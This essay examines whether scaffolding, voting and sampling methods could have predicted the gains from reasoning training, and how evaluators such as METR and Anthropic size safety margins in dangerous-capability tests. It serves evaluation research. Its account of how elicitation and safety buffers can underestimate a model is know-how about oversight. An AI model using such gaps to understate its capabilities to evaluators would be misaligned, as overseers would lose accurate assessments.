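OpenAI's results for GPQA Diamond allow a rough comparison on one test. Voting over 64 samples multiplied GPT-4o's odds of a correct answer by 1.25, while o1's odds in one attempt were 3.3 times GPT-4o's. If o1's gain is equivalent to 9 times the training compute, the gain from voting is equivalent to 9^(log 1.25 / log 3.3), or about 1.5 times. This assumes that equal multiples of compute give equal multiples of the odds, and it combines OpenAI's scores with Epoch AI's compute estimate. Allowing for lucky guesses on four-choice questions raises the figure only to 1.6.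 A better scaffold might have done more, but voting recovered very little of o1's gain, whether measured in odds or compute.

The survey's high estimates also reflect how researchers chose the comparisons. Developers of a new method have a reason to compare it with a larger model when the comparison is flattering. Davidson and colleagues kept the highest estimate from each test unless they saw a reason to reject it. These estimates show what a method can achieve in favourable cases, but an evaluator wants to know what to expect on a test she has not run yet.

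Compute-equivalent gains also become unreliable where the curve is flat. In the invented family above, raising the 10²⁶ model from 87% to 95% would count as a 9-fold gain, although the earlier rise from 43% to 60% counted as only 4.3-fold. With a measurement error of 3 points in either direction, the 9-fold estimate could range from 3 to 64, but the 4.3-fold estimate only from 3.3 to 5.6.

The problem is extreme for Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google fine-tuned on mathematical and scientific text. Davidson and colleagues used a straight-line fit to estimate that fine-tuning was equivalent to multiplying training compute by 5 on GSM8K, or by 6 with majority voting added. On the harder MATH dataset, the estimates were 1,700 and 1.2 million. Voting therefore appears to multiply compute by 1.2 on GSM8K and by about 700 on MATH. Davidson and colleagues found some of these estimates implausibly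 high.

An evaluator also cannot simply multiply the gains from separate techniques. Multiplying a 9-fold gain from chain of thought by a 26-fold gain from a verifier gives 234, but both may fix many of the same mistakes. Davidson and colleagues suspect that combined gains fall well short of the product, though they had too little data to test this.

The claim about breadth has better support, because Ho and Berg checked it across many benchmarks. They compared the average scores of reasoning and non-reasoning models on each benchmark in Epoch AI's collection for which they had matching pairs. Reasoning models showed essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks, but scored more than 5 percentage points higher on most of the others. The benefit was small on a creative writing test and on GeoBench, which tests whether models can identify where a photograph was taken. However, most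 benchmarks consist of well-defined tasks with checkable answers, which are also the easiest tasks to use in reinforcement learning.

Even where reasoning helps, the gain varies between models. *ReasonLab* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions with reasoning switched off and on. Switching it on improved one model's accuracy six times as much as another's, so neither model's gain would have predicted the other's.

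Suppose an evaluator had correctly expected reasoning training to be worth between 1 and 100 times the training compute, with a best guess of 10. For the invented model that starts at 43%, she would predict a score of 69%, with a range from 43% to 87%. A safety margin stated in compute would have the same uncertainty when converted into scores.

### How much of the gain comes from longer answers?

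Reasoning training adds little to the cost of building a model, but it makes each answer longer. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025) that most of the improvement comes from these longer answers. He uses Epoch AI's data on Claude and accepts the assumption that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Ord objects to the even split between training and thinking time. With extended thinking turned off, the newer model still wrote about twice as many tokens as the older one. Some of the improvement that Ho and Berg attributed to training could therefore have come from the extra tokens. They mentioned this problem but did not correct for it.

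To correct for it, Ord plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores against its token counts and drew a trend line through them. He then measured how far Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell below that line at the number of tokens that model used. This distance is the gain from training when answers are the same length. The rest of the improvement comes from longer answers.

| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
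|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH, the full improvement needed about 30 times as many tokens. The straight trend line can't continue to 100%, and Ord acknowledges that using it exaggerates the split on Mock AIME. He reports that with an S-shaped curve, the gain at equal length is still the smaller of the two.

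The 30-fold increase in tokens is consistent with Ho and Berg's central estimate that the whole gain was worth 10 times the training compute. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Ord infers from Villalobos and Atkinson's *Trading off compute in training and inference* (2023) and earlier work on board games that 1,000 times the inference compute is worth about 100 times the training compute. At that rate, 30 times the tokens would be worth 30^(2/3), or about 10, times the training compute.

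More recent data give a similar rate. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (2026), Fernando Ruiloba Portilla compared models trained with about 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, the first group needed 1.6 million inference tokens and the second needed 111,300. The group with a tenth of the training compute therefore needed about 14 times as many tokens, although the post gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or about 25 times. The rate varies by task, and at each level of training compute, scores stop improving beyond some number of tokens.

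But the tokens alone can't explain the improvement, because an untrained model may gain little from them. By the same rule, 64 samples should be equivalent to a 16-fold increase in training compute, but for GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, voting over 64 samples was equivalent to only about a 1.5-fold increase. Ord agrees that reinforcement learning taught Claude to use longer chains of thought productively. Most of the 28 points on MATH therefore probably required both the training and the tokens.

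How the gain is split between training and tokens also depends on which change comes first. Ord starts with training at the old length and then adds tokens, so any gain that requires both is credited to the tokens. If we instead give GPT-4o more tokens first, through a vote over 64 samples, its AIME score rises by 4 points, and almost all of o1-preview's 35-point lead is then credited to training. Both orders are valid, but the second is closer to our evaluator's situation, because she can use more tokens before the training has happened.

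### Who pays for the extra tokens, and for how long?

The distinction between training and inference matters more clearly for cost. Ord estimates that the first reasoning models cost about 1.01 times as much to train as their base models, but up to 30 times as much to run at full performance. The developer pays for training once, but the extra tokens add to the cost of every answer.

Getting the same gain from reinforcement learning instead of inference would take a much larger increase in compute. OpenAI's charts for o1 show the AIME score rising from about 20% to 80% with 100 times the inference compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times the reinforcement learning compute. Ord concludes from the slopes that matching the gain from inference would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

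In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI agrees that reinforcement learning helps largely by making longer outputs useful, but considers the 10,000-fold figure uncertain. That figure is based on a few points from charts that originally had no numbers on the compute axis. In one study at a much smaller scale, a better training algorithm gave more than twice the slope of GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used.

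Epoch AI also estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls by roughly 5 to 10 times a year. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to solve about 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions. GPT-5.2 matched that result that December with about 5 million tokens, at about a third of the total cost. A comparison at equal token cost therefore applies only to the models compared, not to their successors.

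According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, developers once used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for everything after it. Estimates of the compute-equivalent gains for the first reasoning models could therefore leave out the compute used for reinforcement learning. If a developer uses as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, the total doubles, and a tenfold gain reduces training compute only fivefold.

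### Comparing a scaffold and a reasoning model at equal token cost

Most comparisons in late 2024 used different amounts of computation for the scaffold and the reasoning model. An evaluator could correct this by counting all the tokens the scaffold uses, including discarded samples and the calls that judge them, and comparing the scaffold's score with the reasoning model's score at the same token total.

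Such a correction can change the ranking of scaffolds. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (2024) measured performance against tokens for Reflexion, tree search, debate between several copies of a model, and majority voting. With equal budgets, voting often did better than the more elaborate methods, so part of those methods' earlier advantage came from using more computation.

Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) found in *Scale or Reason?* that a model trained to reason can also lose its advantage when budgets are equal. They trained Qwen2.5 models of five sizes on one teacher model's answers, either with or without its long reasoning. This was imitation rather than reinforcement learning, but the comparison was controlled because the teacher and the questions were the same. On open-ended mathematics, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on the reasoning scored 55.4%, slightly above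 the 53.6% of a 14-billion-parameter model trained only on the answers.

The reasoning models' outputs were 7 to 15 times longer, though. At equal inference compute, a larger model trained on short answers usually did as well or better. The exception was open-ended tasks, where reasoning models with at least 7 billion parameters were competitive or ahead. On multiple-choice tests, they scored higher than short-answer models of the same size but used compute less efficiently.

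The size of the token budget matters too. In *The Coupling Tax* (2026), the reasoning model Qwen3-8B answered GSM8K questions with its thinking mode turned on or off. With a limit of 256 tokens, it scored 18.0% with thinking and 87.5% without. Almost all the thinking answers were cut off at this limit, so the low score is weak evidence about the quality of the reasoning. The two modes scored the same only when the limit reached 2,048 tokens.

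*Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) reports a similar result on AMC 2023, a school mathematics contest. With about 700 tokens, a reasoning model scored 51.3% without its thinking phase and 28.9% with it. Both experiments used models already trained to reason, so their short answers may be better than those of an ordinary chat model.

With a very large token budget, one long attempt can work better than a vote over many shorter ones. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) tested small models that periodically summarised their work and continued from the summary. On a set of olympiad mathematics problems, a single attempt of 256,000 tokens did significantly better than a vote over 16 attempts of 16,000 tokens each, which used the same total.

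Our evaluator would therefore need to compare the two systems at several budgets, including the large ones that favour long reasoning. In mid-2024 she could have given GPT-4o 30 times as many tokens by sampling 30 answers. But she had no evidence that it could use them equally well in one continuous attempt, and she could not know how many tokens o1 would use.

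## Can enough search over an untrained model reproduce what reinforcement learning gives?

With an unlimited budget, our evaluator could draw as many answers as she liked from a model before its reinforcement learning. If the training only makes the model more likely to write solutions that it already wrote occasionally, which researchers call sharpening, a large enough set of samples would contain whatever the trained model later produces reliably. She could then see in advance the most that training could achieve. But if training also leads to solutions that the starting model would practically never write, her samples would miss them.

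### Hundreds of attempts for the base model

In April 2025, Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning, allowing each model up to 1,024 attempts per problem. For mathematics they used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B, all trained on problems from GSM8K and MATH. The six mathematics tests ranged from GSM8K to AIME 2024. They also tested programming and problems with diagrams.

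With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, while the trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a block of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the starting model had missed.

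Yue and colleagues also followed one model, Qwen2.5-7B, through training on 2,000 olympiad-level problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain came in the first 150 steps, when coverage hardly changed. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 rose by 3 points and coverage fell by 4. By then the model had gone through the same 2,000 problems about 29 times, so part of the fall may be due to the small training set.

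The base models' coverage does not seem to come from lucky guesses. The hand check described earlier found a sound chain of thought for most of the hardest problems the base model had solved. The trained model did no better, with a sound chain for 23 of 25 such problems on GSM8K and four of six on AIME.

Yue and colleagues also measured the probability that the base model assigned to the trained model's solutions to two AIME problems. Those solutions were about as probable as the likelier of the base model's own. The researchers conclude that the base model bounds the reasoning ability of the trained one. This limit does not apply to imitation, since a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's solutions solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts.

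Smaller experiments since then mostly agree. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) took 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before training and right afterwards. When sampled 64 times on each problem, the untrained model solved all 29 at least once. It succeeded in 23.5% of attempts on average, so many of these problems were near misses. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-14B raised pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. The pass@64 figures match 20 and 19 problems out of 30, so the drop may be a single problem.

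When Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, all six trained models had higher pass@256 on MATH500 than the base model's 96.2%, by at most 1.2 points. This is an exception to their summary, which says that base models overtake trained ones on every benchmark. Their results better support the claim that short training adds little coverage than the claim that it always removes some.

### Why the curves cross

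Training can raise the average score and still reduce coverage. In a hypothetical test, half the problems are easy and half are hard. The base model solves each easy problem 30% of the time and each hard one 2% of the time. Training raises the success rate to 80% on the easy problems but lowers it to 0.1% on the hard ones.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 40% |
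| 4 | 42% | 50% |
| 16 | 64% | 51% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 61% |

After a few attempts, both models have solved nearly all the easy problems, so the rest of the curve depends on the hard ones. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) makes the general point that when k is large, differences in pass@k come almost entirely from the problems with the lowest chance of success per attempt.

Training could make a model worse at hard problems. The model learns nothing from them in the many training steps where all its attempts fail, while it keeps learning from easier problems. The habits it picks up from the easier problems may crowd out the rare approach that a hard problem needs. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) locates the loss in problems like these, which the base model solves unreliably but would solve with repeated attempts. Coverage has little room to fall on problems the base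 model never solves.

The trained model's answers are also less varied than the base model's. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's. Its coverage improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so the loss of variety explains only part of the gap.

### Sampling from a sharpened distribution

If reinforcement learning mainly sharpens the base model's distribution over solutions, sampling differently from the base model might have the same effect. Karan and Du (2025) tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling*, without any training, answer key or scoring model. Their method, power sampling, raises the probability of each complete solution to a power α greater than 1 and rescales the results to add up to 1. This shifts probability from unlikely solutions to likely ones.

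Lowering the temperature is meant to do something similar, but it sharpens each next-token choice separately, without accounting for where the choice leads. For example, suppose a model can begin a problem with step A or step B. Step A always leads to the same solution, with a probability of 40%. Step B leads to one of three solutions, with a probability of 20% each.

- In ordinary sampling, the model chooses A 40% of the time.
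- At low temperature with α = 2, the program squares the probabilities of the two steps, 0.4 and 0.6. The model then chooses A 31% of the time.
- In power sampling with α = 2, the program squares the probabilities of the four solutions. A's solution has a weight of 0.16 and B's three have 0.04 each, so the model chooses A 57% of the time.

Power sampling therefore favours a step that leads to one very likely solution over a step that leads to several less likely ones. Karan and Du argue that this helps with reasoning, where an early step that looks promising can leave the model with no good way to continue.

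No program can list every possible solution to calculate these weights, so Karan and Du approximate them by repeated rewriting.

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens.
2. The program picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there to the end of the block.
3. The program compares how probable the base model finds the two versions. It usually keeps the likelier one but sometimes accepts the other, by a rule that also corrects for how easily the model proposes each version.
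4. After ten such rewrites, the model goes on to the next block.

The table compares the models' results under power sampling (α = 4) with their results after GRPO training on MATH problems. The last column is the gain from power sampling as a fraction of the gain from training.

| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | After training | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
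| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA Diamond | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA Diamond | 27.8% | 30.3% | 31.8% | 35.4% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% | 117% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% | 126% |

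These shares are much higher than those of most scaffolds in the earlier comparisons with o1-preview. Power sampling also kept the base model's coverage on MATH500, while the trained model's coverage levelled off. The method generated about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) describes a version that is more than ten times faster.

Changing the temperature alone recovered 67% of the training gain on MATH500 for the first model and 54% for the second. Power sampling closed 61% and 70% of the remaining gap, respectively. Its wins on HumanEval are less impressive than they look, because the reinforcement-learned models were trained only on mathematics.

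The kind of training matters more, because Karan and Du matched a form of reinforcement learning that hardly changed how long the model reasoned. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 600 tokens per answer before training and 671 afterwards, whereas R1 wrote thousands of tokens of reasoning per competition problem. The sampling result is therefore weak evidence that sampling could match o1 or R1.

### A harder test of power sampling

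The method did much worse on harder problems. Zhang and colleagues ran power sampling on Qwen3-4B-Base with Karan and Du's settings and a limit of 8,192 tokens. It scored 13.8% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 9.6% for ordinary sampling, but always choosing the most likely token scored 13.3%, and the trained model scored 22.9%. Power sampling gave no improvement on the 2024 contest. With the larger Qwen3-8B-Base, it scored lower than ordinary sampling on both contests.

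Even on MATH-500, power sampling recovered only 18% to 27% of the training gain across three models. These figures differ from Karan and Du's partly because Zhang and colleagues sampled their base models at a temperature of 0.6, so the starting scores already included some benefit from sharpening.

On AIME, the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12% to 22% with power sampling, and the share that ended in repetition doubled to 13%. A higher token limit might have reduced the number of unfinished responses.

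Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, doubt that power sampling works for the reason its inventors gave. They found that existing samplers do not come close to the intended distribution with a realistic amount of computation. A much simpler program largely reproduced the gains of a newer version of the method. This program ran several samples in parallel and, at regular intervals, kept the partial solutions that were most likely under the base model.

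They also trained a model to match the sharpened distribution far more closely. The gains were noisy and appeared only for certain models and tasks. The benefit therefore seems to come from picking text to which the base model already assigns high probability. Such a method cannot correct for a mistake that the model rates as more probable than the correct solution, and such mistakes are probably more common on hard problems.

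### The 4% of tokens that matter

Zhang and colleagues then measured where the trained model differs from the base model. They ran both on the same text as it was being generated. The base model wrote each token as usual unless the two models' most likely next tokens differed, in which case the program inserted the trained model's choice.

The base and trained models disagreed at only about 4% of positions. Using the trained model's tokens at those positions raised the base model's pass@1 on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 18.4%. The trained model scored 19.3%, so the substitution recovered 90.5% of the gain from training. On MATH-500, it recovered between 87% and 107% of the gain for three pairs of models.

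A changed token affects everything that follows it. With the borrowed tokens, responses grew from about 3,200 tokens to 6,200, nearly as long as the trained model's, even though the base model wrote 96% of the text. In the successful responses that Zhang and colleagues examined, about three-quarters of the replacements were ordinary wording changes, and only a few were obvious signs of reflection such as "Wait".

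Attempts to make the same few changes with a scaffold failed. Forcing the base model to write "Wait" at positions typical of the trained model lowered pass@1 to 4.5%. Starting with "Alright" and then using the base model's most likely token at the points of disagreement gave 14.7%, but the opening word alone accounted for about two-thirds of that improvement. So the trained model's choices were useful, but an evaluator in mid-2024 would have had no trained model to take them from.

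The mixture, which is the base model with borrowed tokens, also had better coverage than the trained model. With 256 attempts per problem, the mixture solved 67.5% of problems, the trained model 61.4%, and the base model alone 61.6%. The mixture's lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model falls just short of significance. A trained model's own coverage may therefore understate what it has learned, because training also reduced the variety of its answers.

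### When training goes beyond the base model

Several studies found that reinforcement learning can expand coverage. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reported that after prolonged training, a model solved problems that the starting model could not. According to *AuXSpec* (2026), the expansion was greatest where the starting model was weak.

Du and colleagues also saw an effect of longer training, though they did not measure it as coverage. Early in training, their 1.5-billion-parameter model mostly learned to put its answers in the required format. When they trained it for 2,000 more steps after an apparent plateau, its accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, counting correct answers regardless of format.

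Nobody knows exactly what ordinary models saw in pretraining. To avoid this problem, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained their own 100-million-parameter models on artificial word problems that needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then applied reinforcement learning with problems from one of four ranges of difficulty and tested the models on problems with up to 20 operations. An answer counted only if every step was correct, which rules out lucky guesses.

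On problems with 2 to 10 operations, training raised pass@1 but never pass@128, whichever range of problems it used. On longer problems, training on problems with 11 to 14 operations consistently raised pass@128, by up to 42%. It did so even on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved in 128 attempts.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue conclude that true gains require a task that pretraining has not covered heavily, which leaves the model room to improve, and training problems that are hard for the model but occasionally solvable. The model has little new to learn from easier problems and almost never earns a reward on harder ones. Their models also needed some of the basic skills beforehand. Later training carried over to a new setting, such as a school instead of a zoo, when the simplest problems in that setting made up 1% of the pretraining data, but not when they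 made up 0.1% or were absent.

These two conditions could reconcile the conflicting results. Ordinary school and competition mathematics is common in pretraining data, so Yue and colleagues may have tested problems on which reinforcement learning only sharpens abilities the model already has. However, this explanation comes from tiny models and artificial problems, and it is hard to check when a model's pretraining data is secret.

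Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried the idea on five open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used 256 samples per problem to find the limit of each model's ability, trained the model on 20 worked solutions from a stronger one, and then applied reinforcement learning on suitably hard problems, repeating this process three times. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Across the five models, 538 test problems had gone unsolved in 256 attempts, and the models solved 226 of them after the new training.

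These figures do not show what reinforcement learning can do by itself, because learning from the stronger model's solutions is a form of imitation. Yue and colleagues had already found that imitation expands coverage, although 20 solutions per round is very few.

The starting scores are also suspiciously low. In Cai and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B solved 20% of MATH500 in one attempt, while Zhang and colleagues measured 76% for the base version of that model. If the prompt, the length limit or the grading lowered the score, the model could already solve some of the problems counted as unsolved.

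*AuXSpec* gives a cleaner example with a larger model. It trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write formal descriptions of what a program should do, which a computer can test. Within 256 attempts, the model solved 85.7% of about 300 problems before reinforcement learning and 96.3% after it. With only eight attempts, the trained model reached 88.2%. It solved 33 problems that the earlier model never solved, and missed one that the earlier model did solve. However, the earlier model had already learned from worked examples of the task, so it was not a base model, and the gap was still narrowing at 256 attempts.

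Nearly all the evidence on both sides comes from short training runs on open models with at most 32 billion parameters. Yue and colleagues tracked their 7-billion-parameter model over 450 training steps, while DeepSeek trained the 671-billion-parameter R1-Zero for 10,400. None of these experiments compares o1 or R1-Zero with its own base model over hundreds of attempts, so we can't tell from them whether the largest gains were only sharpening.

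### What coverage tells an evaluator without an answer key

Even if reinforcement learning only sharpened the base model's distribution, identifying a correct answer among many samples would still be a different task from producing one. For example, a base model might give the correct answer to a problem with probability 0.02, one particular wrong answer with probability 0.3, and many different wrong answers the rest of the time.

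In 256 samples, the chance of at least one correct answer is 1 − 0.98^256, or 99.4%, so pass@256 will almost certainly count the problem as solved. But on average, about 5 samples are correct and about 77 give the common wrong answer. A majority vote over the same samples will therefore almost certainly return the wrong answer, and drawing more samples makes this more certain.

A scoring model would have to be very accurate to pick out the correct answers. Suppose it accepts every correct answer and only 5% of the wrong ones. It would accept about 5 correct samples and 13 wrong ones, so an answer chosen at random from these would be right only 29% of the time.

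The gap is smaller but still clear in Zhang and colleagues' results for the 120 AIME problems. Their base model solved 10.0% in one attempt and 16.7% by majority vote over 16 attempts, and at least one of the 16 was correct on 30.0%. The trained model scored 19.3% in one attempt, which is better than the base model's majority vote, but it did not reliably solve every problem that the base model had solved at least once.

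Reinforcement learning can do this partly because it has an answer key for its training problems. The reward identifies the rare correct solutions, and the model applies what it learns from them to problems without a key. A search over the base model has no comparable way to identify correct solutions unless the task comes with a test or a proof checker.

An evaluator who has an answer key can use the base model's pass@k as a loose upper bound on the trained model's single-attempt score, at least for tasks like those in these experiments. Qwen2.5-7B's pass@256 before training was 69.1%, more than twice the 28.3% it scored in one attempt after training. Forecasting the trained score would therefore also require a rule linking it to the base model's samples.

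Without an answer key, a researcher can't calculate pass@k. An expert could read some of the samples, but if the model succeeds 2% of the time, there is a 67% chance that none of 20 samples is correct. Even 256 failures in a row are consistent with a success rate of up to 1.2% at the 95% confidence level. Reinforcement learning can build on successes that rare if it samples the problem often enough.

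A correct sample is therefore much more informative than a run of failures. One sound solution to a dangerous task shows that the model can already produce it, and training might make such solutions routine. Coverage near zero is weaker evidence of safety, because Zhang, Neubig and Yue found new ability after training on problems that the base model had almost never solved.

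## What did evaluators expect scaffolding to tell them, and what happened when o1 arrived?

Repeated failure at a task is weak evidence that a model will never learn to do it. Evaluators in 2023 and 2024 planned to test a model in the best scaffold they could build, then add a safety margin for improvements that might come after the test.

### Test, adjust and compare

METR (2024), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, set out this reasoning in an example protocol. The protocol covers agents, which are models in scaffolds that let them use software tools to carry out long tasks with little or no human help.

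1. The evaluator improves the agent on practice tasks by fine-tuning the model, changing the prompts and building a better scaffold.
2. She runs the agent on separate test tasks and combines the results into one score.
3. She adjusts the score for what more training compute, or some months of further elicitation, might add.
4. She compares the adjusted score with thresholds for particular decisions, such as releasing the model or training a stronger one.

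METR's score is a length of time called a horizon. METR sorted its tasks into seven levels by how long they take a skilled person, from level 0 (1 to 4 minutes) to level 6 (64 to 256 hours). If L is the sum of an agent's success rates on the seven levels, its horizon in hours is 4^L/60. An agent that solves every task in levels 0 to 2 and none in higher levels has L = 3 and a horizon of 64/60, or about 1.07 hours.

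METR had no general rule for the size of the adjustment and offered only one limit, which it called very conservative. If the horizon was below one hour, METR thought it unlikely that using or releasing the model, or building a successor with up to four times the effective compute, would carry more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for improvements in training methods.

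In separate guidelines, METR (2024) explained how to carry out the elicitation. The evaluator should at least fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and act as an agent, then put it in the best scaffold available, which must allow chain-of-thought reasoning. She then reads the failed attempts and sorts the failures into three kinds.

| Kind of failure | Example | What the evaluator does |
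|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The agent refuses the task or gets a simple format wrong | Fixes it, even during the final test |
| Real | The model reasons incorrectly about a difficult technical idea | Tries to fix it on the practice tasks, but leaves it in the final test |
| Trade-off | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treats it in either of these ways |

Mistakes in reasoning mostly count as real failures because they have no obvious fix, so they lower the final score. Reinforcement learning later reduced these same mistakes. An evaluator could therefore follow the guidelines perfectly and still get a score far below what the same model would achieve after training, and only the safety margin could cover the difference.

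If a developer's own team could not get much better performance from a model in a month, METR considered that moderately good evidence that nobody else would make huge gains without a large effort. But METR warned that its method could miss a technique that improved reasoning across the board, because evaluators would not find it by looking at any particular failure.

METR also suggested spending at least twice as much on tokens as it would cost to pay a person for the same task. It saw little reason to go far beyond that, because the agents of early 2024 generally did not make good use of much more computation. Later reasoning models could use far more tokens productively.

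METR asked evaluators to finish by stating that they believed their safety margin was sufficient. It wanted someone to check this later by comparing the projected performance with what agents achieved. METR had not yet run a full evaluation under these guidelines, and called its recommendations informed guesses.

### Anthropic's buffers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) gives specific numbers for such a margin. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of risk. Anthropic therefore needed tests that would detect when a model was approaching that level.

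Anthropic planned to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It aimed to set the warning level at about one-sixth of the danger level, measured in effective compute. If a model fell just short of the warning level in one test, its effective compute could quadruple before the next and still be about a factor of 1.5 below the danger level.

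The policy also made some allowance for elicitation. A model counted as dangerous if it could do the dangerous tasks immediately, or after extra post-training that cost less than 1% of its total training cost. In the tests of autonomy, a model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, so a model with a 10% chance per try would pass 65% of the time. Anthropic chose this rule because it expected that a 10% success rate could easily become much higher, so the rule treated coverage as an early sign of what training might make reliable.

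The cost of reasoning training may have been close to the 1% limit. Ord's estimate would put it almost exactly there, though the looser estimate by Epoch AI's Ho and Berg allows for much more. But the limit applied to the best techniques Anthropic knew of at the time of the test, so evaluators could not have applied a training method they had not heard of, however cheap it was.

Anthropic wrote that nobody could yet truly put an upper bound on what a generative model can do, and it did not claim that its own tests did so. It added that it might later need a larger buffer to allow for progress in post-training.

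Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) took effect on 15 October, about a month after OpenAI released o1-preview. Anthropic now planned a full assessment whenever a model had improved by the equivalent of a fourfold increase in effective compute, or whenever six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. It counted these improvements in months because it had no more precise way to measure their effect.

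In a full assessment, Anthropic had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a dangerous threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". It also had to forecast how much test results would improve through further training and elicitation before the next assessment. These forecasts were informal, and Anthropic considered such effects very difficult to estimate. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Eli and Joel had tried to forecast these effects as compute-equivalent gains, for use in policies like Anthropic's. They warned that their work contained a lot of guesswork and was only preparation for experiments.

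Anthropic writes in the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that it cannot say in much detail beforehand which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It instead recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety at each threshold. It publishes its own reasoning in Risk Reports, which it aims to have independent outsiders review. Such an argument can account for gains from training that a fixed multiple would miss. The drawback, as Anthropic acknowledges, is that different parties may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

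### METR's measurement of post-training and scaffolding

In March 2024, METR tried to measure how large a safety margin should be. It used 195 tasks in 12 groups. The tasks included repairing a faulty server, cloning a simple web game, estimating unknown quantities and answering difficult science questions. Question answering and reasoning made up 61% of the total weight. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, and success rates had levelled off by that point.

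METR built four scaffolds of increasing complexity.

- The basic scaffold let the model run commands and Python programs in a loop.
- The chat scaffold did the same through OpenAI's format for messages and tool calls.
- The "all tools" scaffold added web browsing, file editing, vision and tools for structured reasoning.
- The most elaborate scaffold generated eight possible actions at every step and took the one that a reward model rated highest. METR had trained the reward model on 8,947 human ratings of actions.

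To measure the effect of OpenAI's post-training, METR ran the base version of GPT-4 and two released versions in the basic scaffold. It then kept the June 2023 release and changed the scaffold.

| Version of GPT-4 | Scaffold | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Basic | 5% ± 2 |
| June 2023 release | Basic | 30% ± 6 |
| June 2023 release | All tools and reward model | 38% ± 6 |

METR put the gain from OpenAI's post-training at 26 points before rounding, about as much as it gained by replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in the most elaborate scaffold. METR's improvements to the agent added 8 points, which was not statistically significant. Two popular open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's basic one with the same model, so a more elaborate scaffold did not guarantee a better score.

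METR tentatively concluded that it is not easy to make an agent dramatically more capable once the developer has competently fine-tuned the model. If so, an evaluator who tests a well-tuned model in a good scaffold has already elicited most of its capability, and needs to allow only a modest margin for what the test missed.

But the same numbers show that training raised the score about three times as much as scaffolding did. If OpenAI's post-training could add 26 points once, a new kind of post-training might do so again. METR's work on scaffolds would not predict it, because METR had tested whether an outside team could improve a finished model with scaffolds and limited fine-tuning, not how much the developer could improve it with further training.

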